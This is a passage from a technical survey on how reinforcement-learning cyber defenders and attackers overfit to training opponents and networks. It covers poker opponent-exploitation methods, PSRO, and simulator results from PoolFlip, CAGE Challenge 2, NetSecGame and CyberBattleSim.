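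They tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em poker against existing poker programs. They estimated a model of each of seven programs, typically from 5 million hands, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game. They also computed restricted responses, choosing p so that exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale. The table shows the results for the weakest program, A60, with averages and gaps calculated from the published scores.

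| Player | Against A60 | Average against the other seven programs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 | 2,642 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 | 575 |
| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | +51 | 42 |

The poker program A60 was so weak that it lost more to the best response against it than it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet it beat all six best responses to other programs. Training against one opponent can therefore make an agent lose even to opponents that a cautious player beats easily.

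Small changes in the opponent also mattered. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one won 75 against the other, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to that other program. With restricted responses, the same mismatch reduced winnings by only 6. A defender facing a lightly revised version of a familiar attack tool is in a similar position, though the poker programs weren't revised to beat a particular opponent.

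Johanson and colleagues then built adaptive players, each with four counter-strategies and a bandit algorithm that chose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. The player built from best responses did well on average against the four programs it had trained on, but all of its advantage came from one of them. It did poorly against two programs from other developers. The player built from restricted responses beat those two by more than the near-equilibrium program did. Foley and Highnam's controller has not been tested against unfamiliar opponents in this way. The result suggests that such a controller's performance against a new attacker depends heavily on how its specialists were trained.

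Later work confirms that a restricted response can be much less exploitable than the best response. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against an opponent who strayed slightly from equilibrium at many decisions. With p = 0.5, the restricted response captured 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability. The right value of p differed considerably between opponents, so an operator can't choose one value and keep it for all of them.

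### Feigned weakness

A model of the opponent can be wrong because the sample is small and noisy, because the opponent is improving, or because chance has made its play look more cautious than it is (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*). Ganzfried and Sun also describe an opponent who misleads on purpose, playing conservatively at first and turning aggressive once the other side starts to exploit this.

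In the firm's game, the attacker can deceive the defender without losing anything. Suppose the defender splits its attention evenly while it gathers evidence on 40 attacks, and the attacker sends 20 by email and 10 by each of the other routes. The even split scores 0 against any mix, so favoring email doesn't hurt the attacker. The defender then always plays the best response to the totals so far, which at first is to guard email. The attacker switches to the supplier route and wins every time until the best response changes, which takes five or six attacks. If the defender had gathered evidence on 400 attacks instead, the attacker would win about 50 times, because a longer record takes longer to outweigh.

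The attacker profits only because the defender waited to guard email. Guarding it from the start would have gained the defender about 10 points during the first 40 attacks, more than it lost afterwards. Baiting a defender also exposes a real attacker's tools and addresses, although with automation, failed attempts take little effort.

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) traces part of the problem to the usual way of modelling opponents, which counts how often they take each action and assumes that each choice is independent of earlier ones. Counts alone can't distinguish an attacker who is careless at random half the time from one who is careless for a month and then careful for a month. The paper recommends staying with the equilibrium policy if the early rounds reveal no clear weakness. That limits needless risk, but a deceptive opponent can get around it by faking a clear weakness in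 those rounds.

### When exploiting an opponent costs no safety

A restricted response limits the loss from a bad model but still accepts some loss. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when a player can exploit an opponent and still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible and then disproved their conjecture.

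The answer depends on gifts. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium policy of the player's. The player profits from such a mistake without leaving equilibrium, and can put the profit at risk later. One of the algorithms keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero:

1. Compute the best response to the current model of the opponent, and its exploitability.
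2. If its exploitability is no more than k, play it. Otherwise play an equilibrium policy.
3. Observe the opponent's action, and add to k the policy's average score against that action minus the value of the game.

Step 3 uses the average over the player's own random choices, so a lucky guess earns no credit. If a round has many decisions, the algorithm gives credit only for the opponent's observed mistakes and assumes the opponent would have played perfectly everywhere else.

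The firm's three-route game contains no gifts, because every attack mix scores 0 against the even split and is therefore a best response to it. The balance, k, stays at zero, and a safe defender has to forgo the entire 0.25. Suppose attackers also have a fourth route, an old worm that every posture stops, scoring +1 for the defender. No competent attacker would use it, so the equilibrium stays the same, but each time someone does, k rises by 1. The defender can then guard email for one round. If the next attack comes through the supplier, the loss of 1 uses up the balance, and the defender returns to the even split with nothing lost overall. An attacker who uses the worm to build up a false record therefore gives the defender points in advance that offset the defender's later mistakes.

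McCracken and Bowling's earlier method of this kind had a guarantee only for endlessly repeated games, as Jeary and Turrini point out. Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee holds for a match of any length, but it requires the player to have an exact equilibrium policy, and nobody has one for a realistic network. Jeary and Turrini relax this requirement by measuring gifts from the worst-case score of whatever policy the player starts with. The algorithm is then guaranteed to do no worse than the starting policy's worst case, which is a weak guarantee if that policy is poor.

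### Checking a policy before using it

Li and Huang instead fix a maximum exploitability in advance. Their program plays 800 hands against an opponent, starting from an equilibrium policy. At set points, the first after 40 hands, it checks which of the opponent's habits differ clearly from equilibrium, using confidence intervals that remain valid however often it checks. It builds a cautious model from those habits and computes a restricted response. Before using this new policy, it calculates the policy's exploitability over the whole game and discards the policy if the result exceeds the limit. A bad model can therefore reduce the program's gains, but it can't push the worst-case expected loss per hand above the limit.

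The alternative used the same model and the same p but mixed the best response with equilibrium play, like the third policy in the firm's table. It reached 13.6 times the budget in Leduc hold'em. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a worst-case limit to exploratory moves as well, since an opponent can punish a move made only to gather information.

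This helps less in security, where a defender can have little time to gather evidence. Li and Huang found that short matches in a larger version of the game often provided too little evidence to confirm any weakness. Even the 40 hands the program plays before its first check would be too long a wait against many of Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks.

The check is also limited to small games, because it requires a complete description of the game. For larger games, *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains a program to find the best response and uses its winnings as an estimate. High winnings prove a weakness, but the estimate is only a lower bound because the trained opponent may miss the worst attack, so low winnings prove little. Applied to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, the method found games in which AlphaZero predicted a win with high confidence until the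 final moves and then lost. The paper's best guess is that AlphaZero had met such positions only at the start of training and had since forgotten that they were losing. If so, self-play caused the forgetting, because AlphaZero's later opponents no longer led it into those positions.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

The remedies so far adjust a reply to one opponent. A more ambitious approach prepares for many opponents before deployment by training against a growing pool. The standard method is Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed at DeepMind. It works as follows:

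1. Start a pool for each side with one policy, such as choosing actions at random.
2. Play every defender in the pool against every attacker, and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture over each pool, meaning a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy for each side by reinforcement learning, drawing its opponents from the other side's mixture. This gives an approximate best response to the mixture.
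5. Add the new policies to the pools, play the missing pairings, and repeat from step 3.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so each learner trains in a stable environment. Simultaneous learning is hard because the opponents change while the learner trains.

Several older methods are special cases that differ only in how they weight the policies in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which in the firm's game chases the attacker from route to route forever. Equal weights give fictitious play. Taking the weights from the equilibrium of the payoff table gives the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games but may have to add every policy in the game first.

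In the firm's game, the equilibrium of the table becomes the even split only once the double oracle algorithm has all three attacks and all three postures in its pools. If one pool starts with email attacks and the other with the posture that guards email, the algorithm adds, in order, the supplier attack, the posture that stops it, the password attack, and the posture that stops that.

An equilibrium mixture gives no weight to policies that equilibrium play never uses. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against such mixtures may not cope with situations outside equilibrium play, which a clumsy attacker may well create. They therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability. In Leduc hold'em, a fairly high minimum reduced exploitability most, while a lower one worked best for beating a fixed opponent. PSRO also beat fixed opponents by more than a method based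 on fictitious play did, but it ended up more exploitable.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Lanctot and colleagues also designed a test, called joint-policy correlation, for overfitting to a training partner. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then let the first agent from one run play with the second agent from another. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average total reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from separate runs.

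The main test was laser tag in a simple simulated maze, where an agent scores by hitting the other with a beam. It compared independent learners, which treated each other as part of the environment, with a parallel version of PSRO that trained a fixed number of policy levels, ten in the main results.

| Maze | Training | Together (D) | Separate runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Independent | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
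| Smaller | Parallel PSRO | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Larger | Independent | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Larger | Parallel PSRO | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The independent agents had learned habits that worked only with their own partners. Most of PSRO's benefit came from the first few levels. In the larger maze, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In two other games, where the agents had little effect on each other, even independent agents lost almost nothing.

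The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Unlike a security contest, it measures the two agents' combined reward, so a drop shows that they no longer work well together but doesn't show that either became easier to beat. The agents from other runs were also only mildly unfamiliar partners, since they were trained with the same method, and none of them was looking for weaknesses. Still, a developer who trains attackers and defenders together can easily copy the test by repeating the run with new seeds and swapping the partners. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues have since applied PSRO to security in *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated contest for control of computer resources.

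### Halls of fame

Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs had met the same problem earlier. A population that competes only against its current rivals can lose skills that beat earlier ones. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew addressed this with the hall of fame, which keeps past champions as permanent opponents. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a typical set-up in which each neural network plays 12 opponents, eight of them drawn at random from the champions of all previous generations. A network that has lost an old skill loses some of those games and is less likely to reproduce.

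The hall of fame helps prevent forgetting, but it may also slow adaptation. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) reports that Nolfi and Floreano suspected selection depends less and less on beating current opponents as the hall fills up. With one champion per generation and 1,000 generations in the hall, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking one of the latest ten. Reserving some places for current opponents, as that set-up does with the other four, keeps some of the pressure to beat them. PSRO addresses the problem with its payoff table, which it can use to shift weight towards the old opponents that still matter.

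### Attacks that nobody in the pool uses

Neither method can prepare a defender for an attack that is missing from the pool. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) states the limit exactly. Adding up what each side could gain by changing its policy,

exploitability in the full game = exploitability within the pool + discovery gap.

The discovery gap is how much more the two sides could gain by using strategies from outside the pool.

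Suppose the firm's pool contains email and password attacks but no supplier attack. The defender's best policy is to guard email two thirds of the time and passwords one third, which scores +0.33 against either attack. The payoff table shows an equilibrium with exploitability 0 and a comfortable win for the defender. But the same policy scores −0.67 against a supplier attack, which improves the attacker's best result by one point. The table doesn't show this weakness because it includes only the attacks in the pool.

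The next round of PSRO should find the supplier route if the simulator includes it, because step 4 searches for the best reply among all available actions. Further training won't find a route that the simulator leaves out. Potteiger and colleagues had to write two new attack moves into their simulator before any attacker could learn to use them. A larger pool therefore gives better coverage of the attacks its designers have modelled, but its internal scores don't measure performance against the rest.

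### When to specialise

A best response is fragile only if the opponent changes. Much hostile activity does not react to any particular firm. A worm runs the same code everywhere, and a mass phishing campaign sends its messages whether or not one company blocks them. Against such an attacker, the best response is correct, and a more cautious strategy gives up part of what the defender could gain. For example, the near-equilibrium poker program won 93 per hand from A60, when a best response would have won 2,170.

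Ganzfried and Sun add that modest errors in the model need not be dangerous. If no payoff exceeds M in size, there are N actions, and each estimated probability is off by less than δ, then the expected payoff of any reply is off by less than MNδ. In the firm's game, M is 1 and N is 3, so if each attack frequency is within 0.05 of the estimate, guarding email still earns more than 0.10. Ganzfried and Sun therefore consider it too conservative to assume, as restricted Nash response does, that the opponent sometimes plays the most damaging strategy possible. However, their bound is useful only in small games. Poker has so many strategies that the bound guarantees almost nothing there, which fits the 30% loss that Johanson and colleagues saw between two nearly identical programs.

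For a firm with many attackers, p can stand for the share of attacks that come from people or programs that don't react. Under the earlier thresholds, always guarding email is right if p is above 8/9, or about 89%, and the even split is right if p is below two thirds. The first threshold rises with the harm from a missed attack. If the firm lost ten points per miss instead of one, p would have to exceed about 98%. The firm can't learn p from old logs, because attackers who react and attackers who don't may behave identically until the defence changes.

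## Simulated defenders facing attackers they did not train against

In a simulator, an experimenter can measure the overfitting gap directly by training a defender against some attackers, freezing it, and testing it against others on the same network.

### PoolFlip, a game of stealthy takeover

Cadet and colleagues built PoolFlip on FlipIt, a game that van Dijk and others published in 2013. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password or a server, which either can seize at any time with a move called a flip. The attacker might flip it by exploiting a vulnerability, and the defender by resetting a password or restoring a machine. Takeovers are hidden, so a player finds out who owns the resource only by flipping it or by checking, which lowers its score.

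In the experiments, each game lasts 100 steps and has one resource, which the defender owns at the start. A player earns 1 point for each step it owns the resource, loses 1 for each check and 2 for each flip, and loses nothing for taking no action. A player that flipped at every step would therefore lose points overall even if it never lost control. When both sides flip at once, the current owner keeps the resource, so a defender facing an attacker that flips every four steps can keep it throughout the game by flipping in the same steps. Its 25 flips subtract 50 points from the 100 it earns, leaving it with 50.

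The defenders trained against five scripted attackers:

- Periodic flips every four steps.
- Burst flips three times in a row and then goes quiet.
- Awakening flips at random, with a probability that rises the longer it has waited.
- The slow checker checks every four steps and, if it has lost the resource, waits for its next turn in the cycle to flip.
- The fast checker also checks every four steps but flips in the very next step.

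Cadet and colleagues compared three ways of training a defender. A specialist trained against only one attacker. A sequential defender learned a best response to each attacker in turn, in the order Awakening, Burst, Periodic, slow checker, fast checker. The third method, Flip-PSRO, draws an attacker from the pool for each game. After every 100 games, it tests the defender against all five and adjusts the odds so harder attackers come up more often. In the version with the highest average reward, the defender wins a game if it owns the resource more than half the time.

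Flip-PSRO is named after the PSRO method, but in the main experiments the attacker pool never grew and a single defender kept learning. The comparison is therefore mostly between facing a mix of opponents and facing them one after another. The table gives the published average rewards.

| Attacker, in order of sequential training | Specialist | Sequential | Flip-PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awakening | 30.1 | 25.3 | 27.6 |
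| Burst | 42.0 | 9.2 | 27.1 |
| Periodic | 46.5 | 21.9 | 36.8 |
| Slow checker | 57.8 | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Fast checker | 23.7 | 23.5 | 16.4 |
| Average | 40.0 | 23.2 | 31.1 |

The sequential defender earned 99% of the specialist's reward against the last attacker it trained on, 64% against the fourth, 47% against the third, 22% against the second and 84% against the first. Catastrophic forgetting would produce the decline from the last attacker to the second, but the score against the first doesn't fit. As with Foley and Highnam's specialists, only scores from earlier in training could prove that the defender had once done better against these attackers.

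Mixing the opponents raised the average by about 8 points, but against the fast checker, the Flip-PSRO defender earned 7 points less than the sequential one, which had just trained on that attacker. A firm that knew it would face the fast checker next should prefer the sequential defender.

### Seven variants of familiar attackers

Cadet and colleagues then tested the trained defenders on seven new attackers, which they made by changing the rhythm or burst length of the attackers used in training. The sequential defender averaged 14.2 and the Flip-PSRO defender averaged 32.3.

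| Unseen attackers | Sequential | Flip-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Four with a cycle two times as long as in training | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Two with a six-step cycle instead of four | −10.7 | 29.8 |
| One with bursts of six flips instead of three | −19.0 | 4.2 |
| Average of all seven | 14.2 | 32.3 |

The sequential defender did nearly as well as the other defender when the attacker's new cycle was a multiple of the old one. Cadet and colleagues suggest that such an attacker looks like a familiar one that skipped a turn. An attacker with a six-step cycle does not resemble the familiar one, and against it the sequential defender's costs exceeded what it earned from owning the resource.

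The overfitting gap is 23.2 − 14.2 = 9.0 for the sequential defender and 31.1 − 32.3 = −1.2 for Flip-PSRO. The unseen attackers are mostly easier, since six of the seven act less often than the originals, so the negative gap does not show perfect generalisation. A defender that timed its moves to the six-step Periodic attacker could earn about 66 points. The Flip-PSRO defender earned 29.6, less than half of that, although it had earned 36.8 of a possible 50 against the four-step version. It had also overfitted, though much less than the sequential defender.

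Every unseen attacker was a known script with different settings, and none of them learned. The experiment therefore measures how well a defender handles a familiar tool running on a new schedule. It does not test the defender against a new kind of attack.

Two further results suggest that the rankings depend on the details of the game. When the penalty for checking was much smaller, the best scripted strategy was to check at every step and retake the resource as soon as it was lost. When Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the defender to its training pool, with a penalty of 0.1 per check, the defender got worse against the scripted attackers. It concentrated on beating its earlier versions, and play between two copies ended in a stalemate in which both kept checking and retaking the resource. Cadet and colleagues still expect this kind of self-play to help in games with more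 actions.

### How a slower attacker broke a switching defender

CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest held in 2022, has a more detailed network. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes it as 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The attacker tries to reach an important operational server. The organisers supplied the same two types of scripted attacker that Foley and Highnam's specialists faced: B-line, which goes straight for the server, and Meander, which explores each subnet fully before moving to the next.

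The two leading entries both combined policies that had trained against different attackers. Cardiff University's entry had one specialist for B-line and one for Meander, and a hand-written rule chose between them. The runner-up, Keeping it RL, pooled the outputs of many policies. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, re-ran both entries alongside their own agents. The total penalty over games of 30, 50 and 100 steps against each attacker was 54.6 for Cardiff, 56.9 for Keeping it RL, and 57.3 for the best of King and colleagues' agents. Switching between specialists did best against these attackers, which all the agents had trained against.

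King and colleagues then wrote two new attackers, Sleepy B-line and Sleepy Meander, which choose the same moves as the originals but have a 50% chance of doing nothing at each turn. This makes them weaker, so a defender should score better against them, but Cardiff's defender did far worse. In the worst case, its penalty grew by 1,982%, to about 21 times its former size. When it faced Sleepy Meander, its rule selected the specialist for B-line.

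This result shows how a switching design can fail against an unfamiliar attacker. The specialist for Meander might have coped with a slower Meander, but the rule never selected it. Switching had moved the overfitting from the specialists to the rule that chose between them. Foley and Highnam's controller might fail differently or less badly, because it learned when to switch, whereas Cardiff's rule was hand-written.

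King and colleagues' agent improved by about 50% against Sleepy B-line and did about the same or slightly better against Sleepy Meander. They attribute this to its use of a graph, which represents the network as machines and the connections between them. But their agent also had a single policy, so it could not switch to the wrong one, and the comparison doesn't show whether the graph or the single policy explains the result. They also designed both the new attackers and one of the defenders tested, although random pauses are an ordinary change that any attacker might make.

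In another test, they trained a defender against Meander alone. It did slightly worse against Meander than a defender that had trained against both attackers, so training against a second attacker seems to have taught the defender something useful about the first. In PoolFlip, by contrast, every specialist did better than the Flip-PSRO defender against the attacker the specialist had trained on, so specialising helped there, at least in the short run.

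### The same attackers on a changed network

A defender can also overfit to the network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) introduced altered versions of the Challenge 2 network to test this. Two shuffle the order in which the simulator lists the machines in a subnet, and another adds paths between subnets. The defender gets no information about the changes. Shuffling the list doesn't change the network itself, but a neural network that relies on the operational server's data being in a fixed position may respond as if it did.

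King and colleagues went further and shuffled every machine. They had built two kinds of agent. One combines its information about the machines into a single fixed-length list. The other applies the same calculation to each machine, so their order doesn't matter and new machines can be added without retraining. Shuffling changed the second kind's scores by less than 2%. The fixed-list agent's average score fell to −1,951, nearly as bad as the −1,999 it would have got by acting at random.

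The same fixed-list agent had done well against the sleepy attackers. A defender can therefore handle new attackers and still fail badly when its own network changes, so success on one kind of robustness test is weak evidence of success on the other. Adding or removing one machine usually had little effect on the two order-independent agents, but both did poorly when eight new user machines nearly doubled the number of places to attack. They also did slightly worse than the fixed-list agent on the original network, with total penalties of 60.1 and 62.1.

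CAGE Challenge 4 generated a network of a different size for each game, so every entry had to handle changes in the network. The best entry with a learned policy, by King and colleagues, finished fifth overall, behind four entries based on hand-written rules. According to their account of the organisers' review, the other learning entries did poorly mainly because they could not adapt to the random networks.

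### Attack agents on a renumbered network

Attack agents can overfit to a network in the same way. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the numerical addresses of the machines and subnets, keeping services, firewall rules and goals the same. The study used NetSecGame, a simulator in which an attacker starts on a random office machine and has 100 steps to find the server that holds valuable data, break in, and send the data out to the internet. Agents that trained in the simulator used up to five sets of addresses, and every agent was tested on a sixth.

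Only the two meta-learning agents, MAML and Reptile, could update their weights on the new network. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one with little practice.

| Attack agent | Could it update its weights on the new network? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | No | 6.0% |
| DDQN, which reads the full state as text | No | 0% |
| DQN, which reads 12 summary features (two versions) | No | 2.1% and 3.1% |
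| Reptile | Yes | 2.8% |
| MAML | Yes | 40.0% |
| LLM-BERT | No | 51.6% |
| Concept-based Q-learning | No | 65.5% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.1% |

DDQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had won every game on all five training networks. It used a pretrained language model to convert each state into numbers, and the numbers for two states that differed only in their addresses were far apart. The sixth network therefore gave the agent unfamiliar inputs. But memorised addresses can't fully explain such failures, because the simpler DQN agents used features with no addresses in them, and their win rates still fell by an average of 28 percentage points compared with training and testing on the same network.

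The concept-based agent avoided the problem because it never learned machine addresses. Before the agent saw a machine, its translator renamed the machine by its role, for instance as a host with a certain port open. The drawbacks were long training, about 331,000 games, and some guesswork whenever several machines matched the same description.

ReAct is a way of prompting a language model to reason before it acts. Here it used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model, with a prompt containing the rules of the game, examples of valid actions and the last ten moves. It had not trained on the first five networks, so all six were equally new to it. It won 250 of 263 games, and in 12 of its 13 losses it reached the limit on invalid actions. LLM-BERT used smaller models, trained on ReAct's games, to choose its actions. It won about half its games on both familiar and new addresses, so its weakness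 was a general lack of skill rather than overfitting.

Adaptation at test time had mixed results. MAML reached 40% after three rounds of practice on the new network, while Reptile did worse than random with the same practice. MAML also did much better than DQN, which used the same 12 features but did not keep learning during the test. However, MAML had trained on 100,000 games and DQN on 5,000, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from adapting. The practice took 150 games of up to 100 actions each, and an intruder that took that many actions inside a real firm would give the defender many chances to notice it.

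These games had no active defender, so this is overfitting to an environment rather than to an opponent. The results suggest that a firm could stop attack agents that had memorised its network by renumbering it, but that this would do little against an agent driven by a capable language model.

### Learning inside a running network

The defenders described so far learned in simulators because learning requires many mistakes. King and colleagues trained their Challenge 2 agents on 100,000 games of 100 steps each. That would be impractical on a real network, where each step might take several seconds. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) reduced the amount of experience the defender needs so that it could learn on running machines.

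Their network has eight virtual machines running real software with real vulnerabilities, and a program that imitates staff who browse, log in and move files. They call it an operational network, but it has no real users or attackers. Every five seconds the defender receives alerts and other signs from each machine. It can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set up a decoy, or do nothing. The defender's reward falls when the attacker makes progress or when the defence interrupts the simulated staff's work.

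FOE-Dreamer learns in a cycle:

1. The current policy plays one game of about eight minutes on each of eight copies of the network.
2. The system updates a world model, a neural network that predicts what the defender will see next and what reward it will get.
3. The policy practises on sequences that the world model generates, without touching the network.
4. The improved policy returns to the network for another round.

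Most policy updates therefore use no real interaction. Playing continuously on eight copies for three days would produce at most about 4,300 games, and resets and training time would lower that number. At the same pace, 100,000 games would take more than two months.

The defender also infers what kind of opponent it faces. An encoder summarises the defender's recent observations and actions to help predict the attacker's next move. The world model also keeps user activity in a separate component, so the defender is less likely to mistake an administrator's scan for an attack. The two scripted attackers respond differently to decoys. The avoidant one abandons a machine at the first suspicious sign, while the enticed one presses on if the target looks valuable enough. The table gives average scores over five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

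| Defender | Against the avoidant attacker | Against the enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without the separate component for users | −62 | −48 |
| Without that component or the opponent model | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

Rainbow and IQN, standard reinforcement-learning methods without a world model, had the same three days. FOE-Dreamer's losses were roughly half of theirs. The stripped-down version in the third row still beat both, so learning from generated experience accounts for nearly half of the improvement over Rainbow. Adding the opponent model improved the score by 16 points against the avoidant attacker and 10 against the enticed one.

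The encoder learned to predict the attacker's next action and target, using the true values from the testbed as training labels. The trained defender doesn't need these labels, but a real network could not provide them during training. Rainbow and IQN trained without them, so the comparison was not entirely equal.

Du and Kiekintveld tested the defender only against the two attackers it had trained on. The encoder's summaries fell into two clearly separate groups, one for each attacker, which is useful when there are only two. The encoder could still match an unfamiliar attacker to the wrong type, as Cardiff's rule did. Du and Kiekintveld describe failures that hint at this problem. While the encoder's summaries did not make clear which attacker was present, the defender sometimes alternated between isolating and restoring machines, which interrupted users for no benefit.

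### What simulators leave out

A defender learns from whatever the simulator does, including its mistakes. *CybORG++* (2024) found numerous bugs in the software behind CAGE Challenge 2, including defensive actions that did not work as intended. For instance, one decoy was mislabelled as another. These bugs probably influenced the strategies that defenders learned, so published scores may partly reflect skill at working around faults that no real network has. Hicks and colleagues add that simulators often give the defender "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines taken directly from the simulator's records. A defender that relies on such a list would have nothing equivalent to use in a real firm.

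Better simulation removes only part of the problem, because someone still has to translate a network into a game. Hicks and colleagues call this the modelling gap. For example, many simulators make the attacker, users and defender take turns, though in a real network they all act at once, and the order of turns affects what the defender learns. In PoolFlip, where skill is mostly a matter of timing, a small change to the rule for simultaneous flips could change which defender wins.

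The few attempts to move agents out of simulators have had mixed success. Du and Kiekintveld report that policies trained in an early version of the CAGE software succeeded only 66% of the time when the software's developers moved them to a matching network of virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a real system, but only after considerable engineering work.

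Simulated games also usually end after a fixed number of steps, and then the network resets to a clean state. This makes scores easy to compare but leaves out much of what matters for an agent that keeps learning. Hicks and colleagues point out that an intruder may hold access for months or years before acting. A defender that trains on 100-step games can't learn to plan for that, and the tests can't show whether it would forget how to recognise the intruder in the meantime.

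Some apparent overfitting may also be noise. Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method can produce quite different defenders. McFadden and colleagues found that many published policies may not have finished training, so a defender that does badly against a new attacker may have stopped learning too soon rather than specialised too much. Testing saved copies from different points in training could separate these explanations, because a specialising defender gets worse against the new attacker as it improves against the old one, while an undertrained defender improves against both.

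Even a flawless simulator is limited by the attackers its designers put into it. The sleepy attackers and the six-step variants exposed serious weaknesses, though they are only small changes to known scripts. Nobody chose them by searching for the worst attack on a particular defender, so a defender that passes these tests could still lose badly to an attacker that trains against it.

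## Simulated attackers and defenders that train together

A defender can do well against a fixed attacker by learning its behavior. If the attacker trains too, its behavior keeps changing, and it searches for the defender's current weaknesses. Joint training might therefore produce a defender that copes with attackers in general or only with its training partner.

### Why a rising score proves little

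Suppose that during some stretch of training the defender's policy changes from π₁ to π₂ and the attacker's from σ₁ to σ₂. With u(π, σ) as the defender's average score, the change in that score is

u(π₂, σ₂) − u(π₁, σ₁) = [u(π₂, σ₁) − u(π₁, σ₁)] + [u(π₂, σ₂) − u(π₂, σ₁)].

A defender's training curve shows only the sum of two effects, the defender's improvement against the old attacker and the effect of the attacker's own change on the new defender. The curve can therefore rise because the attacker got worse, or stay flat while both sides improve.

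Even a gain that comes entirely from the first bracket may leave the defender no safer. In the two-server game with very small learning steps, the two policies circle the equilibrium. At one point, the defender watches the file server 22% of the time, the attacker strikes it 78% of the time, and the defender scores −0.32. A quarter of the way around the circle, the attacker is back at 78%, the defender has also reached 78%, and the defender scores +0.32. The score rises throughout, but the defender's exploitability is 0.57 at both points because its weak spot has moved from the file server to payroll.

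Developers can save copies of both sides during training and play every defender against every attacker to see whether the defender has become worse against earlier attackers. Since all the copies come from one training run, developers also need opponents from outside it, such as attackers that somebody else wrote or a new attacker trained against the frozen defender.

Filling a large table of pairings takes a lot of computation. For example, twenty defenders and twenty attackers make 400 pairings, each of which needs many simulator runs. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) simulate the pairings that matter most to the equilibrium and predict the other scores with a model trained on all the pairings measured so far. They prove that an error in a defender's score against an attacker matters only in proportion to how much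 the equilibrium uses that attacker, though the proof covers only policies already in the table. On two cyber-defence simulators, their method found the least exploitable equilibria when simulation was most limited.

### An attacker that never got started

CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released in 2021, originally trained only attackers. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns and let the two sides take turns on a ten-machine network. The attacker earns points for taking over machines and finding credentials, and the defender loses whatever the attacker earns. The defender must also keep 60% of the network available or lose 5,000 points.

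In the first version, breaking the availability rule also ended the game. The untrained defender broke it often, so the attacker kept having to start again before it got far into the network. By the time the defender had learned the rule, it could lock the attacker out. The attacker scored only 6 points against the defender it trained with, but this was not evidence of a good defence, because it also scored 6 on a network with no defender. An attacker choosing valid actions at random had scored 61, even though its games averaged only 140 steps instead of 2,000.

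The result resembles disengagement, although here the defender's mistakes caused it. When Kunz and colleagues let games continue after a violation, the attacker's score against its partner rose to 96. In another small simulation, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, 2025) likewise found that the training schedule and reward design were crucial to stable learning.

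Kunz and colleagues then paired some agents with opponents they had not trained against. PPO and A2C in the table are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The figures are the attacker's average scores, so a lower number means a better defence.

| Attacker | No defender | Defender trained against random attacks | Jointly trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | 320.6 | 127.1 | 98.5 |
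| PPO, trained alone | 320.2 | not reported | 137.8 |
| PPO, trained jointly | 117.9 | not reported | 96.4 |

The jointly trained defender held the unfamiliar A2C attacker to about the same score as the attacker it had trained with, so some of what it learned carried over to a new opponent. The evidence that joint training was responsible is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two defenders in the first row overlap (75 to 179 and 76 to 121). Also, both unfamiliar attackers had trained on an undefended network, so neither had learned to get around a defender.

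Joint training did not visibly help the attacker. It scored lower against the defender it trained with than the PPO attacker that had trained alone did. Its score on an undefended network is unclear, because one published table gives 117.9 and another gives 309.7. Kunz and colleagues mention early signs of overfitting in later trials, where a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against it but poorly against an A2C attacker.

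### Coevolution in CAGE Challenge 4

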